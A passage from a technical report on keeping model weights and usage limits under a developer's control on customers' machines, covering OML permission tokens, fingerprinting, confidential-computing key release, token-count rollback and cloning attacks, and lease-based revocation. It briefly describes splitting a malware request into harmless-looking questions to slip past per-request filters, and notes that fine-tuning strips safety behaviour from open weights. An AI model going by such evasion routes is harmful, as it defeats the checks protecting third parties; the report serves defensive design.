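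Software for running downloaded models is easy to get. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) names Ollama and LM Studio, which run compressed versions of models on consumer computers, without the monitoring that a cloud service makes possible. Encrypting the weights doesn't protect them on an ordinary computer, because its administrator can copy them from memory while the model runs.

### OML, a permission check inside the model

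*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes building the permission check into the model's own calculations. The letters stand for open-access, monetizable and loyal, meaning that anyone should be able to download the model and run it locally, the developer can charge for each use, and the model gives useful answers only when the developer has authorised them.

Let M be the original model and x a request. The user sends the developer h(x), which could be a hash of the request. If the developer approves, it uses its secret key k to compute a permission token

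`p = σ(h(x), k)`

where σ works like a digital signature. The protected model takes both x and p. Because the token depends on the request, the user can't reuse it for a different one.

Cheng and colleagues set three numerical standards for the protected model. With a valid token, its answer may differ from M's by at most ε_utility. With an invalid token, its answer must differ from M's by more than ε_robust, which is larger than ε_utility. The extra computation must stay below a fraction ε_overhead of the original amount.

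In this threat model, the attacker can inspect and modify every part of the protected model and has obtained N authorised answers. The attacker must not be able to build a separate model that works without authorisation tokens, or to forge a token for a new request. A model that simply checks a signature before it answers would not meet these requirements, because the attacker can find the check and delete it. Removing the check should take about as much work as training the model again.

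This scheme is stricter than any of the leases above, since each permission covers one request. The user can't stock up on tokens before going offline, because each token depends on a request the user may not have thought of yet. If the developer sees only a hash of the request, it can charge for it but can't tell whether the user wants a poem or a weapon design. To screen requests for harm, the developer would have to read them, and the user would lose much of the privacy that comes with running a model locally.

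### What paying customers can learn

Even a perfectly hidden check would not give complete protection, because authorised answers are also training examples. A customer can collect enough of them to train an imitation. Cheng and colleagues estimate that, under idealised assumptions, an attacker can succeed once N reaches about

`C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²`

Here d measures the complexity of the family of models, ε is the error the attacker will tolerate, δ is the chance of failure, and C is a constant. Halving the error takes about four times as many answers. The developer is supposed to limit each customer to fewer answers than an attacker would need, but a large honest customer may need more than that limit allows. The formula assumes that the attacker can find the model that best fits the answers. This may be much harder in practice, so an attacker could need more answers than the formula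 gives.

### Four ways to hide the check

Obfuscation scatters the licence check through the model's calculations and disguises the code. Developers could use it now, and it adds almost no overhead when the model runs. But Cheng and colleagues concede that it has no provable guarantee and that dedicated attackers could reverse-engineer it. Ordinary obfuscation is only a rough substitute for a much stronger form, called indistinguishability obfuscation, which they prove would be enough for OML if it existed for the kind of model in question.

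A second construction keeps the weights encrypted except inside a trusted execution environment, which decrypts them only after checking the token. Cheng and colleagues rate the overhead of running it as moderate. They thought it would not work for large models because commercial GPUs lacked this protection, but NVIDIA's H100 now provides it in confidential mode.

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The operator would run an encrypted model on an encrypted request and get an encrypted answer, which only the developer could decrypt. This needs no trusted chip, and its security rests on standard mathematical assumptions. But Cheng and colleagues say it is 1,000 to 100,000 times slower, so an answer that normally takes two seconds would take from 33 minutes to more than two days. In the version they describe, the developer could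 also read each answer when decrypting it.

Melange, a hybrid method, protects a small but essential part of the model with hardware or encryption and obfuscates the rest. This adds less overhead than encrypting the whole model, but an attacker can study the rest of the model and may be able to train a replacement for the protected part. Its designers rate its resistance to such an attacker as partial.

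### Fingerprints that expose unlicensed services

OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues built, uses model fingerprints instead of a hidden check. These are secret questions with unusual answers that the developer trains into the model. They are unrelated to the device fingerprints used in product activation.

The system is for companies that host the model for the public. A host signs a licence, pays a deposit and reports every use to a platform, which logs it. Inspectors pose as customers and ask some of the secret questions. If the host's service gives the secret answer and the platform has no record of that request, the host has broken the licence and loses its deposit.

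Suppose a host fails to report a fraction α of its requests. If it can't distinguish the inspectors from other customers, the chance that it escapes n tests is

`(1 − α)^n`

A host that hides 10% of its traffic has about an 88% chance of being caught after 20 tests and a 99% chance after 44. If it hides only 1%, the inspectors need 459 tests to reach 99%. The expected penalty also has to exceed what the host saves by cheating. With a $20,000 deposit and an 88% chance of detection, a host that cheats to save $10,000 in fees can expect to lose about $17,600 of its deposit.

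Cheng and colleagues embedded up to roughly 1,000 fingerprints in a model with about 7 billion parameters while keeping its accuracy on standard language tasks close to that of the original. They also fine-tuned fingerprinted models on ordinary instruction data, as a host might do to adapt a model to its business. With up to 2,000 fingerprints, at least about half survived the fine-tuning, and performance stayed within a few points of the original. If half survive, inspectors who choose questions at random need about 90 tests instead of 44 to catch the host that hides 10% of its traffic.

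A fingerprinted model answers everyone, with or without permission, so the method can only detect unlicensed use afterwards. Cheng and colleagues call this "next-day security". Their own definition of a loyal model requires it to block a forbidden request before producing an answer, which OML 1.0 doesn't do. Detection also depends on inspectors being able to reach the service, so they can't test a model that a bank runs only for its own staff. Someone who downloads the model anonymously has signed no licence and has no deposit to lose.

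### How copying and further training affect each method

The table compares what happens when an operator copies the files or trains the model further. The replies are from Cheng and colleagues.

| Method | Copying | Further training | Authors' reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate licence check | Defeats it, since the weights run in other programs | Unnecessary | The check has to be part of the model's calculations |
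| Obfuscation | The copy still contains the check | May weaken or remove the check | It can be used now but has no proof of security |
| Trusted execution environment | The copy stays encrypted | Impossible without the key | Users have to trust the chip maker and its defences against leaks |
| Homomorphic encryption | The copy produces only encrypted answers | The answers stay encrypted | It is provably secure but too slow for full-size language models |
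| Hybrid | The copy lacks a usable version of the protected part | May supply a replacement for that part | Developers can protect more of the model at a higher cost |
| Fingerprints | The copy works and keeps its fingerprints | Removes some of them | Enough survive ordinary fine-tuning to support later enforcement |

The fine-tuning result for fingerprints covers retraining that hosts do for ordinary reasons. Someone who trains the model specifically to erase fingerprints may remove more of them. Gomes describes the same problem with safety behaviour, which further training can remove quickly and cheaply from models whose weights are public. Developers add both fingerprints and safety behaviour through training, so neither is permanent once an operator can change the weights.

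Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with fingerprints and adding stronger protection to critical parts of a model as the technology matures. They expect the full version of OML to take years of research and compare the task with homomorphic encryption, which took decades of work to become practical.

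## Encrypted models on customers' own servers

A licence check fails once the operator can read the weights, so the developer needs to deliver them in a form that only an approved machine can read. NVIDIA's *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, last updated in June 2026, describes one detailed way to do this, a reference architecture from which suppliers can build products. According to its *Introduction*, the design is for customers who want to process sensitive data on machines they control and depend less on hosted services that charge by use. The developer wants to sell to these customers without revealing the weights.

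### From encrypted weights to a running model

Suppose a bank wants to run a developer's model on its own servers. Under NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the process goes like this.

1. The developer builds and signs an image, a file containing the software for the virtual machine. It encrypts the weights and writes a release policy, which sets out the conditions a machine must meet to get the key. It then loads the key and the policy into a key-management service on the bank's premises.
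2. The bank's administrators configure the server's firmware and operating system, and switch the GPUs to confidential mode.
3. They launch the developer's image as a confidential virtual machine and assign GPUs to it.
4. The verifier sends a fresh nonce. A program in the image collects evidence from the processor and the GPU, along with the measurements of the image, and binds all of it to the nonce.
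5. The verifier compares the evidence with the policy and with reference values, which are the approved measurements. It rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features, revoked certificates and GPUs in an unapproved state.
6. The key broker, the part of the key-management service that hands out keys, confirms who is asking and checks the verifier's result.
7. The broker sends the key into the virtual machine over a secure channel.
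8. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory.
9. The model server starts to accept requests from the bank's applications.

The evidence has to cover both chips because, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) points out, the GPU's protection can't operate without a confidential virtual machine on the processor. If the verifier checked only the GPU, the bank could run altered software on an unprotected processor and read the key there. If it checked only the processor, the weights could end up in a GPU whose memory an administrator can inspect. The shared nonce stops anyone from pairing a fresh report from the processor with an old one from the GPU.

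NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* keeps the image small by limiting it to the model server, the attestation program, GPU libraries and a few programs for startup, certificates and health checks. Remote login is off, so the bank's administrators can't open a session inside the virtual machine. The encrypted weights can be part of the image, sit on a separate disk or be downloaded after startup. Someone who copies them can't use them without the key.

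*3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (Confidential Computing Consortium, 2026) describes a version of this arrangement in which the keys go straight into protected memory and are never written to disk.

### What happens after an unapproved driver update

Suppose the bank learns of a security flaw in NVIDIA's GPU driver, and an administrator wants to install the corrected version that evening. In the setup that NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes, the only NVIDIA driver is inside the developer's image, not on the host computer. The administrator therefore copies the image, replaces the driver and launches the copy.

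The startup process measures the new driver, which changes the measurement of the virtual machine. The attestation program sends genuine, correctly signed evidence, but the verifier can't find the new measurement among its reference values, so it rejects the evidence. The broker then doesn't release the key, and the model server doesn't start. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires the rejection to include a reason, such as the measurement that didn't match, so that the administrator doesn't mistake it for a network fault.

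The administrator meant to make the system safer, but the verifier can't distinguish a security fix from sabotage. To get the new driver running, the developer has to build a new image, record its measurements and approve them. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* also calls for keeping the old reference values so that the bank can return to the previous image if the new one causes trouble. But if the old driver has a flaw that exposes the weights, the developer should withdraw approval for the old image as soon as the new one works. Otherwise an attacker can launch the old image and still receive the key.

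Changes on the bank's side can have the same effect. New host firmware or a new hypervisor may alter the evidence, and changing the number of virtual processors in the virtual machine is enough to block the key. The bank therefore has to coordinate much of its ordinary maintenance with whoever keeps the reference values. If the key service is down, the virtual machine can't get the key and the model doesn't start.

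### How the parties divide control and trust

NVIDIA splits the operator into two roles, the data owner and the platform operator. At the bank, these might be the business department that uses the model and the administrators who run the servers. The table summarizes how NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides responsibilities.

| Party | What it controls | What the others trust it to do | What it should not get |
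| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Weights, image and release policy | Define the approved software | The customer's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs |
| Data owner | Approved users and rules for handling data | Decide which data may enter and what to log | Readable weights or keys |
| Platform operator | Servers, firmware, network and launch | Keep the service available and launch it correctly | Readable weights, keys or the memory of the running model |
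| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Attestation and measurement tools | Implement the checks correctly and fix flaws | Production keys, unless it also runs the key service |
| Key-release authority | Reference values, verifier policy and key service | Apply the policy and keep an audit record | Control of the servers or virtual machines, by default |

NVIDIA's table has no row for the chip makers, although both sides have to trust them as well.

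The bank also has to trust the developer's sealed image. NVIDIA suggests that customers with high security needs may want to review the source code, bring in an outside auditor or ask for reproducible builds. The bank keeps control of the network. In NVIDIA's *Network and Service Integration*, the firewall lets the virtual machine contact the verifier, the key service and a few other approved destinations, and blocks general internet access. This makes it harder for a dishonest developer to extract the bank's data, although an image could still hide data in encrypted traffic to an approved destination.

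### Why content limits have to be in the image

The developer does not see the bank's inputs or outputs, which is a main reason for the bank to buy the system. The developer can therefore restrict requests only by training the model to refuse some of them or by putting a filter into the approved image.

A filter inside the image is hard for the bank to remove, because removing it changes the measurement and the altered image gets no key. A filter anywhere else is much weaker, because the bank can change it without affecting the measurement. NVIDIA's design places the gateway, prompt handling and user authorisation outside the virtual machine and leaves them to the application's developer, who works under the data owner's policy. If an AI developer relies on a filter in the bank's gateway, only the contract prevents the bank from removing it.

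Even a filter in the image has less information than a hosted service. Suppose a bank employee wants help with malware and splits the job into 20 harmless-looking questions over a week. A developer that hosts the model might notice the pattern in the account's history. If the model runs on the bank's servers, a filter that screens one request at a time would probably miss the pattern, and the developer couldn't search for it later. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* calls for an audit record of attestation and key release that excludes prompts and responses.

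The developer also won't know that the filter is blocking legitimate users, such as the bank's fraud investigators, unless the bank complains. Correcting the filter takes a new image, newly approved measurements and a restart, whereas the developer of a hosted service can change its filter without involving the customer.

The developer can restrict the key to the bank's machines, but the bank decides which of its employees may use the model. Under NVIDIA's firewall rules, traffic for the developer's licensing or telemetry is optional, "if contractually allowed", so a developer that wants to count the employees' requests has to negotiate for usage reports.

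### Who administers the key service

NVIDIA says in its conclusion that the developer controls the keys, but in the flow above, the developer loads those keys into a service on the customer's premises. Both can be true only if the customer can host the service without being able to change its rules. NVIDIA does intend such a division, with the developer controlling the policy for the model's key and the customer controlling infrastructure and availability.

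That division matters because a bank administrator who could edit the reference values could extract the model without breaking any cryptography. The administrator would build an image that copies the decrypted weights to an ordinary disk, add the image's measurement to the approved list and launch it. The chips would sign genuine evidence, the verifier would find a match and the broker would release the key, leaving the bank with a readable copy of the model. NVIDIA lists a compromised attestation or key-release administrator among the threats that its design does not protect against.

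NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* has a parallel version for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. In this version, the platform operator and the software supplier register the reference values, while the developer still signs its software and sets the release policy. The operator can't approve its own version of the model server if the policy requires a valid signature from the developer as well as an approved measurement. But if the policy relies only on the registered values, the operator helps decide what counts as complying with the restrictions placed on it.

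Fortanix, a security company, supplies the key service in NVIDIA's main example. One of its products checks the evidence and another stores the keys, which is the combination that ANSSI thought lacked mature software. Fortanix can run both as an online service, or the customer can run them. I think these arrangements give the developer very different amounts of control:

- If the developer or Fortanix runs the service remotely, the bank's administrators can't alter the policy, and the developer can refuse a key whenever the model restarts. The bank can't restart the model if the connection is down, and the service learns when each machine starts.
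- If the service runs at the bank but only the developer can change its policy, the model can restart without an outside connection. However, the bank can disconnect the service, and then a decision to revoke the key won't reach it.
- If the bank administers both the service and the policy, the developer is back to relying on the contract, even though the weights arrived encrypted.

If the developer disables the key, decryption fails the next time the virtual machine starts. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, so a machine that already holds the weights in memory can keep answering requests until it restarts. A bank could keep using a revoked model by leaving the machine on. To end access sooner, the developer has to make the running software renew its authorization.

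Customers will also want rules for revocation, because a bank that uses the model in its daily business needs to know who can stop the model from running. The Kubernetes version of NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires a record of who disabled key release, why, what was affected and how the parties approve recovery. It doesn't specify which party should have the authority to disable key release.

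The verifier needs NVIDIA's reference values for the GPU, and a site without an internet connection has to store them in advance. The site's list of revoked certificates may also be out of date, so the verifier could accept a GPU that NVIDIA has since rejected. NVIDIA requires companies that sell products that cache this data to publish how often they refresh it and to warn customers that NVIDIA may update it more often.

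### Attacks that the design does not cover

NVIDIA is fairly open about what it leaves out, and some of these gaps mainly endanger the customer. For instance, a developer could supply a malicious image, or the application could write the bank's prompts into its own logs.

A bug in the model server can harm both the developer and the customer. Someone might send a request that exploits the bug and makes the server reveal its memory, which holds the weights and other users' prompts.

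Another gap is side channels, which are indirect clues, such as timing or patterns of memory access, that let an attacker work out protected information without reading it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* tests how the GPU starts up in confidential mode and protects data, and looks for leaks through the interfaces that remain untrusted. Its findings were reported to NVIDIA.

NVIDIA also excludes physical attack. In a cloud data centre, an attacker would first have to get into the building. Here the customer owns the building and the server, so this may be the most important exclusion for a developer worried about that customer.

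The last item is denial of service, where the platform operator switches off the server, blocks the network or refuses to launch the virtual machine. This is mostly harmless to usage limits, since a model that isn't running can't exceed them. But an operator that blocks only the developer's usage reports might keep the model running without anyone counting its use, unless the image stops the model when reports don't get through.

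The choice of GPU also affects how much the design protects, because large models have to be spread over several GPUs. NVIDIA warned in release notes for the older Hopper generation that the multi-GPU mode leaves traffic between GPUs unencrypted. The newer HGX B200 and B300 systems encrypt it across up to eight GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. The design doesn't cover a model too large for one server if the platform doesn't support confidential computing across servers, according to NVIDIA's *Sizing and Performance*.

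The worked example in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* is smaller still. Its server has eight GPUs with about 96 GB of memory each, but the profile specifies using only one. At one byte per parameter, that GPU could hold at most about 96 billion parameters, with no room for anything else. The model NVIDIA used for its own speed tests has 397 billion. The example shows that the release process works, but a developer with a very large model would need one of the bigger systems.

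### Which frontier models customers can get

Google's Gemini is the furthest along. In April 2025, Shirodkar announced in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (2025) that the models would come to Google Distributed Cloud, Google's system for customers' own premises, with a public preview on NVIDIA's Blackwell systems from the third quarter of that year. He also described Gemini as available on the isolated edition, which is authorised for US government work at the Secret and Top Secret levels.

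In May 2026, NVIDIA reported that Gemini 3.0 was "now available in preview" on Dell PowerEdge XE9780 servers, with confidential computing. Dell's *Choice Without Compromise* was more cautious, naming only the Gemini 3 Flash models and describing Google and Dell as "bringing" them to these servers. This suggests that by May customers could try Gemini with confidential computing on Dell hardware, but that it was not yet generally available.

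SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, was at an earlier stage. NVIDIA announced in May that SpaceXAI "will also bring" its latest models to Dell's on-premises systems, and Dell again described the work as under way. NVIDIA now writes on its product page that Dell and SpaceXAI "use" confidential computing to protect weights and customer data. This marketing summary includes no release date or named customer, so I wouldn't treat it as evidence that the product has shipped.

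OpenAI's agreement with Dell, announced at the same time, differs from these projects. It will connect OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to data that customers keep on Dell systems, but neither company announced that OpenAI's weights would run there. Deepgram, a speech-recognition company, is a smaller example on NVIDIA's product page. It works with Fortanix to protect its models on customers' premises.

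None of the announcements about Gemini or SpaceXAI explains who administers the keys. These deployments may also divide roles differently from NVIDIA's blueprint. Google sells Distributed Cloud as a fully managed system, which suggests that Google does much of the work that NVIDIA assigns to the customer's platform operator. NVIDIA also offers a "bare-metal" option, in which the AI developer itself operates and verifies dedicated machines on the customer's premises. A developer that runs the machines has less need to check them remotely, but the customer must let an outside company run part of its data centre.

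### What confidential mode costs in speed

NVIDIA advertises confidential computing at 98% of normal performance or, more carefully, "up to" 98%. It tested a 397-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 on an HGX B300 system with confidential mode on and off, using two prompt lengths and between 4 and 256 simultaneous requests. The table shows how much confidential mode reduced throughput, the number of tokens (pieces of text) each GPU produces per second.

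| Simultaneous requests | Loss with prompts of 1,024 tokens | Loss with prompts of 8,192 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Only two of the 14 results reach 98% of normal speed. The average loss is about 4.9% for the shorter prompts and 2.8% for the longer ones. In the worst case, a bank that needs 100 GPUs without confidential mode would need about 109 with it. The extra GPUs are a real expense, but probably not enough to deter a customer that can't send its data to a hosted service.

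The loss comes mostly from encrypting the traffic between processor and GPU. This adds a fixed delay to each piece of work that the processor sends to the GPU, so work sent in many small pieces slows down more than work sent in a few large ones. NVIDIA reduced the effect by changing the software that runs the model, so a customer with an older version may see larger losses.

NVIDIA also measured how long users wait for the first word of an answer, but left those times out of its published results. The results also don't cover startup, when the machine has to attest, obtain the key, and decrypt and load the weights. The reference architecture gives no performance figures of its own and advises customers to measure all of these on their own systems.

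Independent figures are scarce. Allen and colleagues reported a loss of under 7% for a small Llama model, which is in the same range, but that figure is for the older H100. Red Hat's *Confidential virtual machines vs VMs latency analysis* (2025) compares confidential and ordinary virtual machines on AMD processors, with test runs of up to seven days to catch rare delays. It covers only the processor side, so it can't confirm NVIDIA's claim about GPUs.

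## Counting use and ending access on the operator's machine

In NVIDIA's design, a bank can keep using a revoked model until the machine restarts, and the developer can't see how much the bank uses it. Mithril Security, a confidential-computing company, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, built AIGovTool, a small demonstration that addresses both problems. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes how it works.

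### The Mithril Security demonstration

An "AI custodian" (the developer) owns a valuable model, and an "AI borrower" (the operator) runs it on its own infrastructure but must not get the weights.

1. The custodian ships the borrower a server with an Intel SGX processor. Its software runs in an enclave, a process that SGX protects from the rest of the machine. The enclave doesn't contain the model yet.
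2. The custodian starts its own server and sets a budget, which is the number of requests the user may make.
3. The enclave contacts the custodian's server and attests. The two agree on an encryption key that the borrower can't read.
4. If the evidence is correct, the custodian sends the model.
5. A user sends a request. The enclave checks that the user has budget left, runs the model and returns the answer.
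6. When the budget runs out, the enclave asks the custodian for more, and the custodian agrees or refuses.
7. The custodian can shut down its server at any time. The enclave then refuses all further requests.

Mithril Security demonstrated this with COVIDNet, a model that detects signs of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The demonstration shows a user running out of requests and the enclave no longer answering after the custodian's server shuts down, but it doesn't include a borrower who tries to cheat.

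The tool was meant to give the custodian reliable figures on how much computing the borrower does, but it counts requests. Counting requests works for X-rays, since each one takes about the same amount of work. With a language model, one request may be a single question and the next a 500-page document, so a developer would want to count tokens instead.

Shutting down the server to revoke access cuts off every borrower that depends on it, and a power failure has the same effect. A custodian with several borrowers could instead cut off just one by refusing to extend that borrower's budget.

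Mithril Security proposed but did not demonstrate the more ambitious uses of the technology, such as proving that a model came from particular code and data, or that its training stayed within a limit. The demonstration didn't use GPUs, and Mithril Security no longer maintains BlindAI, the software behind the demonstration.

The description is also unclear about where the tool keeps the running total. In one passage, the enclave checks with the custodian's server before every request. In another, the enclave checks the budget itself and contacts the custodian only to extend it. A total kept on the borrower's machine needs much more protection than one on the custodian's server, which the borrower can't reach.

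### Why a count is harder to check than a configuration

An approved program has the same measurement whether it has processed ten tokens or ten million, so attestation can't show that its token count is correct.

While the enclave runs, the operator can't change the total in its memory. But a restart clears the memory, so the enclave has to save the total in a file on a disk that the operator controls. SGX lets the enclave seal the file by encrypting it with a key that depends on the processor and on the identity of the program or its developer. The operator can't read or edit a sealed file, but can carry out a rollback attack by keeping an old copy and putting it back later.

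Other TEEs share this weakness with SGX. *Chimera* (2026), a paper on systems that keep records consistent across several machines, warns that TEEs still lack state continuity, the guarantee that a program resumes in the state it was in before an interruption.

### How one million tokens become five million

Suppose a developer sells a company an allowance of 1,000,000 tokens, and the enclave records the number used in a sealed file. The company copies the file while the count is still 0. After using up the allowance, it stops the enclave, puts the old file back and restarts. The old file is genuine, so the enclave accepts its count of 0 and allows another 1,000,000 tokens. The company can repeat this as often as it likes.

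It can also launch five copies of the enclave from the same file. Each copy keeps its own total and allows 1,000,000 tokens, so the company gets 5,000,000. If it has already used some of the allowance, it gains less. With a limit of L tokens, u tokens already used and k copies, the total is

`u + k × (L − u)`

If the company makes the five copies after using 400,000 tokens, it can process 400,000 + 5 × 600,000 = 3,400,000 tokens in total. If it combines the two attacks, using five copies that each start from 0 and go back to the old file three times, it can process 20,000,000 tokens, and every attestation is genuine.

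Running several copies of a large model at once is expensive, because five copies need about five times the hardware. But to restore a file, the company only has to do a restart.

An honest company may also restore an old file, for example from a backup after a disk failure. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) presents REBOUND, a framework that permits authorised rollbacks and keeps a version history rooted in the hardware, so a TEE can prove every change to its saved state. A developer could then approve a restoration without losing track of the tokens used before it.

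### Keeping the total on the developer's server

The most dependable remedy is to keep the total where the operator can't reset it to an earlier value. If the enclave checks with the developer's server before each request, the operator can't get more tokens by using an old file or an extra copy. But each request then has to wait for the server, and the customer faces the same outages and loss of privacy as with a very short lease.

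The developer can reduce these drawbacks by releasing the allowance in blocks. Suppose the server hands out 10,000 tokens at a time and subtracts each block from the total immediately. The enclave keeps its current block only in memory, so the operator has no old file to restore. Each extra copy has to request its own block, which comes out of the same 1,000,000-token total. The server must encrypt each block's authorisation to a temporary key inside one particular enclave, or the operator could give the same authorisation to several copies.

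The enclave now contacts the developer 100 times over the whole allowance, and the developer learns only roughly when the company is busy. The company loses at most 10,000 tokens in a crash, or 1% of what it bought. If the connection fails, the company can use the rest of its current block and then has to stop. With larger blocks, it can work longer offline but can lose more tokens in a crash.

### Counters that only rise

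On an isolated network, the machine has to protect the total itself. It can use a monotonic counter, a number in protected hardware or firmware that software can increase but never decrease. Each time the enclave saves its total, it raises the counter and writes the new value into the sealed file. When the enclave restarts, it compares the value in the file with the counter. If the file contains 7 and the counter is at 52, the file is old and the enclave rejects it.

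The counter can cause trouble for honest customers. If the power fails after the enclave raises the counter but before it saves the file, the two numbers disagree, just as they would after an attack. The developer then needs a recovery procedure that operators can't use to get free tokens.

Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) report in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* that hardware counters are not available for SGX in the cloud. The alternative is a trusted third party that stores the latest state, but they say such parties are hard to find in practice.

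### Stopping extra copies

A monotonic counter doesn't necessarily stop cloning, which means running several copies of the same enclave. If the company launches five copies from the latest file, each copy finds that the file matches the counter and starts work. SGX sets no limit on the number of copies, and Intel acknowledges that it has no mechanism to distinguish them.

Briongos and colleagues examined 72 SGX applications and found 14 that were vulnerable to cloning. Three of the 14 already used monotonic counters to stop rollbacks. Another seven saved no state, so they had nothing to roll back, but an attacker could still run several copies and connect different users to each. The researchers also describe how rollback or cloning can defeat a limit on password guesses, a usage limit much like a token allowance.

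One remedy is to use the hardware counter to record total use, for instance by raising it by one for every 1,000 tokens. Five copies that share the counter then share one allowance. The enclave must update the counter during normal use, not just when it saves a file, and the counter must be able to handle that many updates.

Another remedy is to detect copies. Briongos and colleagues had earlier built CloneBuster, which repeatedly fills part of the processor's cache (a small, fast memory) and times how long the data takes to read back. A second copy of the same program uses the same part of the cache and pushes out the first copy's data, which slows the reads. CloneBuster needs no special hardware and adds about 800 lines of code. It scored up to 0.99 on a scale where 1 means no missed copies and no false alarms, even with a demanding program running in the background. If the developer responds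 to an alarm by cutting off access, a false alarm could still shut out a paying customer.

SGX prevents one machine from opening a file that another machine sealed. But if the developer's key service gives the key to every machine that passes attestation, the operator can start a fresh copy on each of five machines, so the service must track how many machines hold a key. Gomes lists single-instance enforcement, a hardware limit of one running copy, as a defence against large undeclared deployments.

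### Clocks that the operator can't set

A monthly allowance needs a trustworthy clock, just as an expiry date does. Otherwise, an operator could move the clock forward and use next month's tokens early. The developer's server can supply the time while the machine is online, but offline the enclave depends on the processor for it. Wilde, Briongos and colleagues (2026) note in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* that Intel's TDX includes a trusted timer but that SGX lost its timer in 2020.

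Their own system, Keyfort, offers two clocks. One counts only the time the processor spends running a particular enclave. It suits a licence for 100 hours of use but not one that ends on Friday, because the operator could stretch that licence by pausing the enclave. The other clock counts the time since the machine last restarted, including time when the enclave is paused. It resets to zero at each restart, so it can't show how long the machine was off. A cautious developer would therefore require a new lease after every restart, which could leave an isolated site without its model until somebody delivers the lease.

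### Keyfort's combined protection

Keyfort combines trusted time with protection against rollback and cloning. Wilde and colleagues designed it mainly for cars with RISC-V processors. Car makers face a similar problem to AI developers, because the owner controls the machine and may want to bypass a subscription or under-report use.

Keyfort adds its checks to the security monitor, the trusted firmware that manages enclaves. The monitor stores monotonic counters and the latest version number of each program. It blocks older versions, which might have known flaws, and limits how many copies can run at once, normally to one. The attestation report includes the version number and this limit, so a remote developer can check both.

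On many systems, the key for the sealed file depends on the exact program that wrote the file, so an updated version can't read the old total. If the developer lets the new version start from 0, each update gives the operator a new allowance. Keyfort passes the saved state from the old version to the new one under a temporary key and doesn't let both run at once. It moves state to another machine in much the same way. If a message gets lost at the wrong moment during a move, neither copy runs and the monitor raises an alarm, because Wilde and colleagues preferred an interruption to two active copies.

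The system adds about 750 lines of code to the trusted firmware. Of these, 50 are for trusted time, 160 for state continuity, and 540 for updates and moves. For enclaves with up to 16 KB of saved state, an update interrupts service for less than 10 milliseconds and a move for less than 0.7 seconds. With 1 MB of state, an update interrupts service for 2.9 seconds and a move for 3.7 seconds. A usage total takes up only a few bytes, so the shorter times apply, provided the developer delivers the weights separately.

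Keyfort needs storage that resists rollback, because otherwise an attacker could restore an old state of the security monitor, including its counters. Wilde and colleagues also assume that nobody can compromise the monitor or the hardware. They tested the prototype on a small development board that supports at most three enclaves at a time. The results show that the protection can add little overhead, but they don't show that it exists for the servers that run large models.

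### Three ways to end access

A developer can refuse the next key, let a lease lapse or order a running model to stop.

| Method | When access ends | Without a network connection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse the next key | When the model next restarts | Works only if the key service is outside the isolated site |
| Let a lease lapse | When the current lease runs out | Works if the machine has a clock the operator can't set |
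| Stop the running model | Within seconds of the order arriving | Doesn't work, because the order can't arrive |

Suppose the developer revokes a customer's access three days into a 14-day lease. Access ends when the lease expires 11 days later, even if the operator disconnects the machine from the network. With only NVIDIA's flow, a machine that already has its key could run for months if nobody restarts it. An order to stop could end access almost immediately, but an operator that expects one can block it.

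The lease can end access on an offline machine because the model stops unless the developer renews it. Mithril Security's off-switch works the same way, except that each permission covers only one request. It therefore ends access very quickly, but an honest borrower can't use the model without a connection. A token allowance also runs out offline if the machine protects the total against rollback and cloning.

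To stop a model that is already in memory, the software must delete the key, erase the decrypted weights and stop answering requests. Deleting the key alone isn't enough, because the software has already used it to decrypt the weights. The developer has to build these steps into the approved program, because nobody outside can trigger them once the machine is offline.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

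In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a specification that combines key release with a lease. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

The manifest identifies a model's weights and specifies which software may run them and what evidence the machine must supply. The model's builder and a custodian both sign it. In WCM, the custodian is the party that runs the key service, while in the Mithril demonstration it is the model's owner. The key service accepts only a manifest it already recognises, because otherwise an operator could write and sign a more lenient one and submit it with a request for the key. Whoever configures the service therefore still has a great deal of power.

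After receiving the key, the software has to renew its authorisation on a set schedule. If it misses a renewal, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key.

However, the people who deploy WCM have to connect the renewal rule to the program that answers requests and supply a suitable clock. If the operator can set the clock back, the lease may never lapse. Siddique also cautions that a change of status in the Python code doesn't prove that a production system has erased its memory.

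WCM is a developer preview, and its specification has not reached version 1.0. In Siddique's test, the software released a key for an approved measurement and withheld it for a changed one. But the evidence was synthetic, the key was a placeholder and no model was loaded. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that the public example runs the key service and the protected program in one ordinary Python process.

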